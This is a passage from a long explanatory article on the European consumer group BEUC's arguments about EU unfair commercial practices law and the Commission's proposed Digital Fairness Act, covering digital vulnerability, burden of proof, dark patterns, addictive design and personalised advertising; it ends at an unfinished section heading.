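# BEUC on AI chatbots, manipulation and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

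## BEUC and the EU law on unfair commercial practices

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is a Brussels federation of national consumer groups that represents consumers in EU lawmaking. Its initials come from its French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. BEUC argues that EU consumer law should protect people from manipulation by digital services, including AI services such as chatbots. Much of its argument concerns the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005, which bans unfair business practices towards consumers in every sector. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed replacing the directive with a regulation called the Digital Fairness Act (DFA), which is not yet law.

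BEUC is a lobbying organisation listed in the EU's register of interest representatives, and it sets out its demands in position papers. Its main paper on this subject, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), carries a notice of EU co-funding and the usual disclaimer that the views are the authors' own. Public money therefore supports some of BEUC's campaigning for changes in EU law. BEUC's opponents in this debate are mostly trade associations, which also have their own interests.

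National member groups supply much of the evidence. Between March and September 2025, for example, 14 of them in 12 countries monitored around 650 influencer posts and videos for hidden advertising, according to the newsletter item *Commission Publishes DFA Consultation Summary Report*. Consumer groups can also act on what they find, because the UCPD requires every EU country to let organisations with a legitimate interest take a business to court or complain to an authority. Each country may choose which of the two it offers. In cross-border cases, organisations can alert the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) Network of national authorities.

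### How the directive judges a practice

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) gives a court or authority a series of tests, from the specific to the general. The court or authority can start with the blacklist in Annex I, which originally had 31 entries. A practice on the list is unfair in all circumstances, and nobody has to show that it influenced anyone.

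If the practice is not on the blacklist, the court asks whether it is misleading or aggressive. A practice can be misleading because it gives false information, leaves out information that the consumer needs, or has an overall presentation that is likely to deceive the average consumer, even if every fact is correct. A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or "undue influence", which means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. In each case, the practice must also cause, or be likely to cause, the consumer to take a "transactional decision" that he would not otherwise have taken.

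The general clause covers practices that the more specific rules do not. Under this clause, a practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. First, it must breach professional diligence, the skill and care that people may reasonably expect of a business in its field, in line with honest market practice or good faith. Second, it must materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or be likely to do so.

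A web shop might offer headphones for €60 next to a clock counting down from ten minutes. When the clock reaches zero, it restarts and the price doesn't change. Entry 7 of the blacklist covers false claims that a product, or an offer on particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time, when the trader makes them to rush consumers so that they can't make an informed choice. The fake clock fits that description, so no further assessment is needed to find the practice unfair.

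If the page never mentions an offer and the clock just runs beside the shopping basket, the trader may insist that it makes no claim about price or stock. A court that agrees entry 7 does not apply can still find the presentation misleading, but it would have to consider how the average consumer would understand an unexplained clock and whether it would change what that person does. The ban on aggressive practices seems less likely to apply. One clock is hardly coercion, but timing and persistence count in the assessment, so a clock combined with a stream of pop-ups would be more likely to breach the ban.

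In a last variation, the price really does rise after ten minutes and the page explains this clearly, but the shop sets the deadline only for visitors whose past clicks suggest that they buy hastily under pressure. A court might call that undue influence. If it does not, only the general clause could apply, and the court would have to decide whether singling out hasty buyers is compatible with honest market practice. The directive does not specifically answer this, and BEUC objects to leaving courts to work out case by case what professional diligence requires online.

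### When scrolling counts as a decision

Every route except the blacklist depends on the consumer's transactional decision. The European Parliament and Council defined such a decision as any decision on whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it or dispose of it, or to exercise a contractual right. Deciding to do nothing counts too.

How broadly "transactional decision" is defined matters a great deal for services that make money from users' attention. A social media feed may be free to use, while its operator earns money from the advertising people see as long as they stay. If only purchases and similar steps counted, a design that keeps people scrolling might not affect any transactional decision, in which case most of the directive would not apply to it. A free chatbot designed to prolong conversations raises the same problem.

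The Commission took the broad view in its 2021 guidance on the directive, which treats continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. BEUC finds this convincing because longer use can bring the business more advertising revenue. But the definition concerns the consumer's choices about a product rather than the trader's income, so a court might hesitate to accept that argument. The guidance does not bind courts, so BEUC asked lawmakers to write the broad reading into the law. The Commission's proposal does so in Article 3(3), as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

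### Why BEUC calls the directive a safety net

Several other EU laws apply to the same businesses. The Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 mainly covers the information traders must give before a contract and the right to withdraw from a distance sale, so it has less to do with how traders persuade consumers. The Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits manipulative interfaces only on online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD or EU data protection law already covers. The AI Act applies only to AI systems, and some of its duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk.

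BEUC describes the UCPD as a "safety net" with minimum requirements for all sectors, because an ordinary web shop or subscription service can fall outside the special rules on manipulation. The directive's text supports this description. If a more specific EU rule conflicts with the UCPD, the specific rule prevails on that point and the UCPD still covers the rest. BEUC argues that the directive, which dates from 2005, "urgently needs to be reworked".

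### From the Fitness Check to the proposal

The Commission announced in November 2020 that it would examine whether consumers needed more protection online. In May 2022 it launched the Fitness Check, an evaluation of the UCPD, the Consumer Rights Directive and the Unfair Contract Terms Directive. BEUC submitted a paper in February 2023 that started from "digital asymmetry", the advantage a business has online because it controls the interface and holds data about the consumer. To correct this, BEUC (2023) asked for new consumer rights, including the right not to be tracked, to receive offers without personalisation and to communicate with a human.

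The results came out in October 2024. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check of EU consumer law* (2024), the directives' objectives remained valid and their technology-neutral approach was worth keeping, but they had only partly achieved a high level of protection online. The Commission found legal uncertainty, gaps in certain areas and too little enforcement by authorities and private parties. It also found very little case law on digital practices, because testing the law in court carried considerable risk and a difficult burden of proof. Businesses could not translate the general principles into concrete design decisions.

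The figure that campaigners quote most, at least €7.9 billion in harm to EU consumers each year, comes from the same evaluation. The European Commission called it "a conservative estimate" of the detriment from consumers' problems in the digital environment, with the highest levels among younger people. The summary gives the result without the calculation and notes limitations and uncertainties in the evidence base. BEUC attributes the whole sum to unfair business practices, which is a somewhat stronger claim than the summary makes, since a problem experienced online need not come from an unlawful or even an unfair practice. For comparison, the Commission put the cost to businesses of complying with all three directives at roughly €511 million to €737 million a year. The two figures give a sense of scale but don't show what a new law would save.

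BEUC welcomed the findings the next day. It noted in *European Commission reveals blind spots in protecting consumers online* (2024) that it had identified the same gaps and had long called for changes.

A public consultation on a new law followed. It opened on 17 July 2025, according to a submission by BEREC (2025), the body of European telecoms regulators, and closed on 24 October, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing in *Digital Fairness Act and Digital Omnibus*. The responses show what different respondents want, but they do not represent the EU population, as the European Commission cautions in *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025).

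BEUC published its full list of demands on 2 December 2025. The 14 recommendations first address the foundations of the UCPD, including its concept of the average consumer and the burden of proof. They then cover particular practices, from dark patterns (interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make) to the resale of event tickets. In March 2026 BEUC also signed a letter that tried to answer the economic objection. *Joint call for an ambitious Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argued that clearer rules would strengthen Europe's competitiveness.

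According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal of 11 November 2026, COM(2026) 1100, repeals the UCPD, re-enacts its substance as a regulation, and adds a chapter on digital fairness with nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. A regulation applies directly, whereas a directive needs a national law in each member state to take effect. Under Article 5(4)(c), any breach of the new chapter's obligations is automatically unfair. In the example of the honest clock, a court would no longer need to debate professional diligence if one of the new rules covered the practice.

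Until now, only the EU's legislature could amend the blacklist. The proposal would also let the Commission add deceptive designs to it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome this but think the power should cover the whole blacklist, including practices in physical shops. They also call the proposal's title a misnomer, since the regulation would cover offline as well as online commerce, and think "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" would be more accurate.

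The DFA came with proposals for a directive to simplify consumer rules and a new CPC Regulation, which would let the Commission itself investigate and fine companies in certain cross-border cases. The DFA also relies on the EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September 2026 on the protection of minors. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), the Commission expects the new rules to save more than €13 billion by sparing people excessive prices and unwanted subscriptions. The article gives no period for that sum, so it is not directly comparable with the yearly €7.9 billion.

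As of 12 November, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not taken positions on the text, and both can change it. If they adopt it with the proposed timetable, the rules will apply 12 months after entry into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers this short for a law that would require so many businesses to redesign their interfaces.

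BEUC gave its support on 10 November, the day before publication. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, its Director General, Agustín Reyna, called the DFA "a much-needed tool" for giving people back control of the time and money they spend online. He urged Parliament and the Council to stand firm behind its objective. BEUC promised to comment on the text itself the following day. The statement endorses the plan and its announced aims but does not assess individual articles against BEUC's 14 recommendations.

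### Is the existing law enough?

Technology companies have consistently argued that the EU already has the rules it needs. In its response to the consultation, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for the digital industry, said that existing consumer, data protection and digital laws explicitly address practices such as influencer marketing and subscription traps. It warned that new concepts like a general duty of "fairness by design" would create vague standards.

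In March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) published a joint industry letter challenging the evidence for the DFA. According to the letter, the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of its evaluations and impact assessments, had found that evidence insufficiently robust. However, the footnote cites the board's opinion on the Fitness Check, dated October 2024, two years before the proposal existed. Criticism of that evaluation does weaken the case built on it, including the €7.9 billion figure, but the opinion did not assess the DFA or the later work behind it.

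CCIA Europe, which represents computer and communications companies, repeated the objection on the day of the proposal in a press release, Peters (2026), *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission’s Recent Pledge*. CCIA concedes that an EU-wide regulation might reduce differences between countries. But it objects that the DFA adds requirements on deceptive design, addictive design and personalised advertising, where the DSA, the Consumer Rights Directive and data protection law already apply and authorities have yet to enforce them consistently. It also expects several authorities to oversee similar practices under different laws, which its policy manager Albane Vannier calls an "enforcement maze". CCIA would prefer the EU to enforce its existing laws.

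The fake countdown clock supports the industry's position. It has been illegal since the UCPD took effect, and if shops still use one, another ban is an odd remedy. BEUC's reply is stronger for less obvious practices. It argues that the newer digital laws are limited in scope and that it is very unclear how consumer law applies to digital practices, and the Fitness Check supports both points. The clearest example of the gap is the DSA's ban on manipulative interfaces, which does not cover a trader that only runs its own web shop. The DFA's equivalent would apply to every trader with an online interface.

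Elsewhere the proposal does overlap with other laws, and its drafters have dealt with this unevenly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposal exempts platforms from its rules on personalised advertising where the DSA's corresponding rules already bind them. The overlap on addictive design is harder to defend, since the KIDS Act also targets it.

CCIA's preference for enforcement first also faces a legal obstacle. CCIA supports cross-border cooperation through a revised CPC framework, but the Commission can only enforce provisions that apply directly, and the UCPD's do not because it is a directive. To enforce the old rules centrally, the EU would have to turn them into a regulation, which is half of what the DFA does. That need does not justify the other half, the new chapter on digital fairness, which has to be justified by evidence about particular practices.

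## Who counts as vulnerable online, and who must prove unfairness

BEUC's demands on particular practices rest on a more general argument about power. An online business decides what each visitor sees and often holds data about that visitor. It can test versions of a page, keep the one that sells most, and adapt it to the individual. Anyone can be tired, distressed or short of money, so anyone may be easy to exploit at some moment. BEUC concludes that the law should stop treating vulnerability as the trait of a few groups.

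The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) currently treats vulnerability mostly as a trait of particular groups. Courts normally ask how a practice would affect the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, courts consider the average member of that group instead. They also do this when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", provided the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect. Someone whose husband died last month doesn't obviously belong to any such group.

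### From digital vulnerability to digital asymmetry

The argument comes from research that BEUC commissioned in 2020, published as *EU Consumer Protection 2.0* (2021) by Helberger, Lynskey and colleagues. An addendum by Helberger, Micklitz and Rott, *The Regulatory Gap* (2021), explains that the study developed the idea of digital vulnerability and translated it into the legal concept of digital asymmetry. The change of term is useful for a court because a consumer's vulnerability is hard to establish and intrusive to investigate, while asymmetry concerns what the business controls and knows.

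BEUC took up both ideas. In *Towards European Digital Fairness* (2023), it described digital vulnerability as a "universal state of susceptibility" to the exploitation of power imbalances between trader and consumer. Some causes lie with the consumer, such as cognitive biases or information overload, and others lie in the surroundings, such as default settings and how an interface presents options.

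Helberger, Kas and colleagues then wrote a second commissioned report, *Digital Fairness for Consumers* (2024), with proposals for legislation. BEUC's summary lists changes to the rules on proof, design obligations alongside duties to inform, and a standard of professional diligence that covers more than economic interests. Albert, Sax and Helberger, two of whom worked on both reports, published the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* in May 2026. They trace manipulative design to business models that depend on engagement, and argue that rules about isolated decisions miss interfaces designed to wear people down over time.

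BEUC and these researchers agree closely, but this is not independent confirmation, because BEUC commissioned much of the work on which both rely.

### How far the premises hold

Online businesses clearly control their interfaces. A supermarket also arranges its shelves to sell more, but it can't rearrange them for each customer, as an online business can.

The claim about data fits some businesses much better than others. BEUC describes datasets that often combine search histories, messages, browsing habits and predictions of economic status. A large platform may hold data like this, but a small web shop, which the UCPD also covers, may know little more than what is in the customer's basket. A rule that presumed every trader knew as much as a large platform would be wrong about many of them.

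BEUC gives less evidence that businesses exploit moments of weakness. In 2023 it wrote that AI can detect distress, exhaustion, grief or the influence of medication in real time and exploit them, but it cited no company that does so. The law firm Osborne Clarke agrees in *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025) that traders can detect grief or financial stress and tailor their practices to it. Neither organisation says how often traders do this. The capability may justify a preventive rule, but it doesn't show that harm is widespread.

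The conclusion also does not fully follow from the premises. Even if everyone is vulnerable sometimes, a person comparing phone tariffs on a calm afternoon may be the observant consumer the law imagines. BEUC has worded its demands on this point with some care. In 2023 it wanted the UCPD to recognise digital vulnerability alongside the existing group test. In 2025 it asked lawmakers to make the definition of the average consumer reflect the "potential vulnerability" of all consumers online, without offering draft wording.

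### What the Court held in Compass Banca

The EU Court of Justice had a chance to revise the concept of the average consumer in Compass Banca (C-646/22). Italy's competition authority had objected to how the bank sold personal loans together with unrelated insurance. Customers signed the two contracts with no time in between, according to the *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou* (2024), the advisory opinion that preceded the judgment. The bank challenged the decision, and the Italian Council of State asked whether the average consumer was still the fully rational actor of economic theory, given psychologists' findings on the limits of human reasoning.

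On 14 November 2024 the Court answered that the definition does not rule out impaired decision-making, including through cognitive biases. It added that the mere risk of a bias does not necessarily mean that a practice materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour, as the legal site IPPT summarises in *CJEU* (2025). A national court still has to find that the practice does so. Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, points to another passage, under which a practice is not banned if it would mislead only "a very credulous or naïve consumer". Hinrichs and De Hert, in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, call the judgment a "cautious update".

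BEUC considers the Compass Banca ruling flexible but insufficient, because it does not establish that all consumers may be vulnerable online. The problem is perhaps narrower than BEUC suggests. The Court made room for biases that the notional average person shares, such as a tendency to hurry when something seems scarce. But the ruling does little for people when personalisation exploits how they differ from the average, for example by targeting someone who lost money gambling last night.

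BEUC also points out that EU lawmakers already accept situational vulnerability in other laws. The AI Act refers to a person's "specific social or economic situation", and the Political Advertising Regulation recognises that advertisers can choose when and where people are sensitive to a message. In its non-binding guidance on the UCPD, the Commission also interprets vulnerability broadly.

### Objections to a universal category

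Osborne Clarke argues that the existing tests already adapt to different contexts and that a new benchmark could leave businesses unsure which standard applies. Also, if the law calls every internet user vulnerable, courts can no longer use the term to identify people who need more protection, such as children or people with dementia.

BEUC can answer the second point by keeping the group test, as it proposed in 2023. The complaint about uncertainty is harder to answer while BEUC asks for a definition that can "evolve over time". Its best reply is that the present law is also uncertain, as the Fitness Check found, but that doesn't make a new definition any clearer. Albert and colleagues make a more promising proposal, which is to make exploiting digital asymmetry or vulnerability an explicit breach of professional diligence. A court could then focus on what the business did, with less need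 to classify its customer.

Industry also objects on privacy grounds. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) reports on a roundtable the association held in Brussels on 9 September 2026. Many participants agreed that a definition based on personal circumstances could push companies to collect or infer more sensitive information, for example about health, to work out who is vulnerable. This would conflict with data minimisation, the principle that companies should process no more personal data than they need.

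The objection is serious for any rule that depends on recognising vulnerable individuals. It applies much less to BEUC's version, because a business that must treat every visitor as potentially vulnerable has no reason to find out which ones are. The Commission takes a different approach. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, its proposed rules on personalised advertising and pricing expressly do not oblige traders to process extra data to identify minors or vulnerable people. The drawback is that a trader who doesn't know about a vulnerability may fall outside the prohibition.

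### Fairness by design and by default

BEUC wants the definition of professional diligence to require fairness by design and by default online. Fairness by design means considering consumers' interests while building an interface, instead of adding a warning afterwards. Fairness by default means the settings are fair even if the consumer never touches them, which matters because people tend to accept defaults. BEUC's model is EU data protection law, which already requires data protection by design and by default.

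BEUC suggests the duty could include, for example, behavioural testing to ensure that interfaces do not mislead. Suppose a streaming service offers a free trial that turns into a paid subscription. The company probably measures how many visitors sign up on each version of the page. Under the duty, it might also ask a sample of visitors what they will pay and when, and drop any version that most of them misunderstood.

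This task is fairly concrete, so it partly answers DIGITALEUROPE's complaint that fairness by design is a vague standard, though someone would still have to decide how many misunderstandings are too many. In its 2023 paper, BEUC set a much less workable standard by expecting traders to "prevent identifiable decision-making biases". No interface can do that completely, if only because one option has to come first in a list.

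BEUC wants the duty to apply along the whole value chain because traders often use interfaces developed by other companies. A small shop that buys its checkout page may be unable to test or change it.

### Proving that a notice was false or targeted

A woman looking at a hotel room online might see a notice that it is in "high demand", book at once and later suspect a trick. A screenshot proves that the notice appeared, but she would need the company's data to find out how many other people wanted the room, or whether the site showed her the notice because her earlier clicks suggested that she responds to pressure.

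BEUC uses high-demand notices to argue that consumers cannot prove such practices. The example supports BEUC somewhat less than it seems to, because the UCPD already lets courts require a trader to substantiate factual claims, and "high demand" is arguably one. The directive may therefore help the woman show that the notice was false, if she gets as far as a court. It gives her no comparable help in showing that the company targeted her with a true notice.

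Authorities can also struggle to prove their case. In January 2023 the Italian Council of State overturned a €10 million penalty against Apple because it found insufficient proof that a software update had caused later battery problems. BEUC cites the case as an example of how hard it is to gather evidence against technology companies. The case shows that the burden of proof can decide the outcome, but the court may have been right that the evidence was insufficient.

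Under BEUC's remedy, the woman would only have to present indications of an unfair practice. She might show that a friend viewing the same room at the same time saw no notice. The hotel site would then have to prove it had complied with the law, presumably by producing its records. BEUC wants this to apply particularly to unfair personalisation, dark patterns and addictive design. This is more moderate than its 2023 position, which was that traders should demonstrate compliance wherever digital asymmetry existed, with no mention of indications from the consumer.

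If a court or authority in the same country had already found the practice illegal in a final decision, the site could no longer dispute that it was unfair. A common position of the CPC Network would have the same effect. In a claim for damages, the court would also presume that the unfair practice had caused the harm. BEUC's wording limits that presumption to causation, so the woman would presumably still have to show what she had lost.

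Shifting the burden of proof after an initial indication is the easiest part to defend. The revised Product Liability Directive already eases the burden when technical complexity makes a claim hard to prove, and the business is usually the only party with the records. But a very low threshold for what counts as an indication would invite speculative claims. The presumption from earlier findings is more drastic, since the trader could not rebut it. A common position comes from enforcement authorities rather than a court. Companies also change their interfaces so often that they will dispute whether the earlier finding concerned the same practice.

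### What the Commission proposed

Article 5(3) of the DFA proposal adopts part of BEUC's argument about vulnerability. It keeps age and credulity, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds any "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. A recent widow would probably qualify, but somebody who is tired and scrolling at midnight probably would not, because the circumstance has to be grave. The Commission has widened the exception without accepting that all consumers are potentially vulnerable online.

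The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the wording comes from the UCPD's rules on aggressive practices. Under those rules, courts already consider whether a trader knowingly exploited such a misfortune. Britain's new consumer legislation also takes account of circumstances such as divorce or job loss, according to Osborne Clarke.

BEUC seems to have got less of what it wanted on diligence. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the substance of the general clause as carried over from the UCPD, which suggests that the basic standard would not change. In 2025 the Commission had consulted on a general duty of fairness by design, and on reversing the burden of proof where claimants have disproportionate difficulty obtaining information. The memorandum's opening summary mentions neither idea. It lists rules on particular practices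 and refers to unspecified "horizontal measures", so it does not settle whether the burden of proof would change.

Even where a breach of the new digital fairness chapter is automatically unfair, a claimant must still prove the facts of the breach, which is the hard part of the hotel case.

Public enforcement could help with that. Article 30(4) would let the Commission investigate "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current CPC rules, these are practices likely to harm consumers in at least two thirds of the member states, which together have at least two thirds of the EU population. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For national fines in coordinated cases, the maximum must be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover data are unavailable. A company with worldwide turnover of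 €10 billion, including €1 billion in those countries, would risk a Commission fine of up to €600 million, while the national maximum could be as low as €40 million.

BEUC supports giving the Commission enforcement powers. Investigators can demand records that a consumer cannot, so these powers would make unfairness easier to prove in the largest cases. They would do less for a consumer seeking compensation from a shop that trades in only one country. Even after a fine in a large case, customers would still have to bring their own claims for damages. BEUC's presumption would let them rely on earlier findings by national courts, national authorities or the CPC Network, but lawmakers would have to add the Commission's decisions to that list.

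## Dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation

BEUC's demands on interfaces concern three practices. A dark pattern distorts a user's choice, for example by hiding the button that refuses an offer. Addictive design keeps people using a service for longer than they intended. Personalisation uses data about a person to decide which offers, prices or advertisements they see. BEUC also makes demands on influencers, game currencies, subscriptions and ticket resale. The Commission's proposal has rules on at least the first three of these.

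A single app can combine all three practices. Suppose a clothing app's records show that Marta usually buys late at night. At 11.15 p.m. the app sends her a notification about winter coats. She opens it and scrolls through an endless feed. An hour later she chooses a coat, but before she can pay, a full-screen page offers her a paid delivery membership, with a large button to accept and a faint link to refuse. The timing of the notification is personalisation, the endless feed is addictive design, and the membership page is a dark pattern. After an hour of scrolling, Marta is tired and more likely to miss the faint link.

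### Dark patterns

BEUC's most prominent figure comes from a behavioural study that the Commission published in 2022, which found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the most popular websites and apps used by EU consumers. BEUC repeated the figure just before the proposal. It may not hold for small web shops. A site with one over-prominent "accept all" button also counts the same as a site with a dozen dark patterns, and the figure doesn't measure how many people those designs misled. BEUC's own 2023 survey comes a little closer to measuring the effect on people. It found that 61% of consumers sometimes felt pressured to buy by websites or apps, though an honest deadline can also create that pressure.

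Dark patterns are evidently common, but it is often unclear which are illegal. The UCPD's blacklist covers false time limits but not trick questions, emotional language or options displayed with unequal prominence. Courts therefore have to judge these under general principles that do not mention interfaces.

The ban on manipulative interfaces in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't cover ordinary web shops or, according to BEUC, video games. Article 25(2) also excludes anything the UCPD covers, and the UCPD applies in every sector. Read literally, this exclusion removes most of what the ban seems to prohibit, even on platforms, and BEUC considers it unclear whether the ban protects consumers at all.

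BEUC therefore wants lawmakers to add 14 practices to the blacklist, along with a general ban modelled on Article 25 to cover future designs. Several of the 14 are easy to recognise, such as adding products to the basket without consent or making a service harder to leave than to join. Others seem too broad for a list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. One entry covers giving certain options more prominence, which could stop a phone company from highlighting its cheapest tariff. Another covers pressure through scarcity claims without distinguishing false claims from true ones, although a traveller may want to know that a train has only two seats left.

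Article 10 of the DFA proposal contains a shorter list and the general ban, which forbids any trader to use interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A new part of the blacklist names ten designs, the same number that Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) had reported two days earlier. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), writes that they include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways of refusing and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The European Commission also wants to blacklist false claims of low stock, which would not affect a train company whose claims are true.

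Marta's membership page shows why the blacklist matters. If the faint link matches a blacklisted design, the page is illegal without further proof of manipulation. Otherwise, an authority has to show that the page is likely to manipulate people, and "manipulate" is hardly more precise than the tests courts apply today. BEUC expects a general ban to bring more legal clarity than the UCPD's existing principles. The ban would probably make clear which traders it covers, but not which designs it prohibits.

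The Commission could add to the list by delegated act, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects this to raise a constitutional question. The EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a new absolute prohibition might be one of them. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole blacklist, which would make the law more consistent but would also extend a power that is legally in doubt.

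Peters quotes CCIA's head of policy, Alexandre Roure, who has a more practical worry that the ban on repeated prompts could cover reminders to enable multi-factor authentication or check security warnings. This is a fair criticism of the wording, and it also applies to BEUC's version, which covers any repeated request to reconsider a choice. An exception for genuine security and privacy reminders would solve the problem.

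### Addictive design

A ban on distorting people's choices does not obviously cover Marta's endless feed, because she can keep scrolling without choosing anything. BEUC accepts that marketers have always sought attention and that this isn't unfair in itself. But it objects to features that may cause "addiction-like behaviour", such as infinite scroll, video autoplay, excessive notifications, rewards for continued use, and engagement-based recommender systems, which use behavioural data to choose content that will hold people's attention.

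BEUC attributes the effect to dopamine, a neurotransmitter the brain releases when a person anticipates a reward, such as new content at the bottom of a screen. Over time, users may need more stimulation to feel the same reward. BEUC adds that Facebook's former president Sean Parker admitted in 2017 that the platform's design deliberately exploited this cycle. Dopamine release proves less than BEUC suggests, because BEUC itself says tasty food and sport also trigger it.

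A more useful measure is whether people do something other than what they intended. In a survey for the Fitness Check, 31% of consumers said they had spent more time or money than planned because of features such as autoplay. These are people's own explanations, and they may be wrong about the cause. BEUC also cites a European Parliament report in which one in four children and young people showed problematic smartphone use resembling addiction. That figure is worrying, but it covers phone use in general and doesn't isolate the effect of design.

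In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that the new rules could avert €13.7 billion of harm a year, Domínguez de Olazábal reports. The estimate counts lost time as well as money, so not all of it is money that consumers would otherwise have paid to traders. It appears to be the source of the "more than €13 billion" quoted when the Commission presented the DFA, which would make that figure annual too.

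Existing EU law sets few firm limits on addictive design. The DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks of addictive interfaces, but largely leaves them to decide how. The Commission has used its powers under the DSA, and *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that it criticised TikTok's recommender system as harmful in early November 2026. Guidelines on protecting minors also apply to other platforms but are not binding. A streaming service or language app that isn't a platform falls under the UCPD, which does not mention addictive design. In December 2023, the European Parliament called on the Commission to propose legislation on the subject.

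BEUC wants businesses to switch these features off by default, and wants lawmakers to ban them for minors. Adults who turned on a recommender system could see and change the parameters it uses. The Commission's proposed EU KIDS Act would prohibit addictive features for children, while Article 17 of its proposed DFA would require services to let users turn them off. Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks, which count how many days in a row someone has used an app, and the Commission could add other features later. Marta's feed would stop at the end of a page by default under BEUC's rule, but under Article 17 it would continue until she turned off uninterrupted scrolling.

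The Commission considered switching the features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Ströbele Romero reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen publicly gave a more appealing reason, which was that many adults like these features, such as streaks that encourage them to exercise or learn a language. She promised that the off switch would have to be very visible.

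Domínguez de Olazábal replies that enjoying a service is little evidence that people want companies to keep testing ways to prolong their use of it. She adds that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because the figure excludes everyone who opposed action and the respondents had chosen to take part. Her main objection is that the rule relies on users to protect themselves. This is much stronger, because a person absorbed in a feed is unlikely to look for the setting that would end it.

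She also fears a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing controls that annoy people until someone proposes weakening the law. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the DFA for the Greens in the European Parliament, makes the same comparison. This comparison is also a problem for BEUC's position, because cookie banners spread under rules that require consent first. If infinite scroll were off by default, services would have a strong incentive to keep asking people to turn it on.

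BEUC's default would therefore depend on the ban on repeated prompts. With that ban, the default looks like the better rule for infinite scroll and autoplay, since people who like these features would need to agree only once. The argument is weaker for streaks in a language app, which may help people do what they already planned to do.

Domínguez de Olazábal points out that some features covered by Article 17 might already be unlawful as manipulative design or unfair practices, even if users can switch them off. She wants lawmakers to clarify this, because a company could otherwise cite the off switch as a defence.

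### Personalised offers and advertising

In 2018 a Commission study found that 61% of e-commerce websites personalised offers, for instance by changing the order of search results. BEUC accepts that this can be convenient, such as when a shoe shop first shows someone with very large feet the pairs that fit. But a shop can use the same data to hide cheap offers from people who are likely to pay more, and advertisers can use it to find people's weak points. BEUC's Norwegian and German members have highlighted profiles with labels such as "eating disorder", "speculative investments" and "fragile senior".

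BEUC cites a Fitness Check study of 53 dating and gambling apps and websites as evidence that advertisers exploit such weaknesses. In that study, 42% of the advertising seemed to be linked to consumers' vulnerabilities. Lonely people and heavy gamblers are probably overrepresented among the users of these services, so the figure is weak evidence about advertising elsewhere. The link is also uncertain, because a casino advert on a betting site may match the site without any profile of the person who sees it.

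In BEUC's 2023 survey, 60% of consumers considered the analysis and monetisation of personal data unfair, while 16% considered it fair. The question was about data use in general, and an opinion that something is unfair doesn't establish that it caused harm. But the result does not seem to depend on a campaign group asking the question. In a 2022 survey by the advertising industry's European Interactive Digital Advertising Alliance, 68% of consumers worried that businesses could misuse their data or exploit their vulnerabilities.

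BEUC wants personalised offers to be off by default, with parameters that people can adjust if they turn them on. It also wants a complete ban on personalisation that exploits a vulnerability. For advertising based on tracking or profiling, it asks lawmakers only to consider a general ban, which it hopes would encourage other business models. The Commission has not backed such a ban. According to Ströbele Romero, one of its officials told journalists that personalised advertising remained a lawful business model.

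Article 12 of the DFA extends two prohibitions from the DSA to traders that are not online platforms. They may not target advertising by profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor. They also may not use special categories of data, such as data on health or religion, to target anyone. The first ban covers a shop that holds a child's date of birth, but not one that knows nothing about its visitors' ages. A profile that rates a user as 80% likely to be under 18 would be harder to judge.

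This rule would cover only some of the labels that worry BEUC. An advertiser could not use "eating disorder", because it is health information. "Fragile senior" might count as health data, depending on what the label is based on. "Speculative investments" almost certainly would not, so a broker could still use it to offer risky trades to someone who had just lost his savings. The impact assessment's preferred option included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, Article 12 does not. An authority could still try to stop the broker under the general rules on unfair practices, but how those rules would apply is uncertain.

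### One coat at two prices

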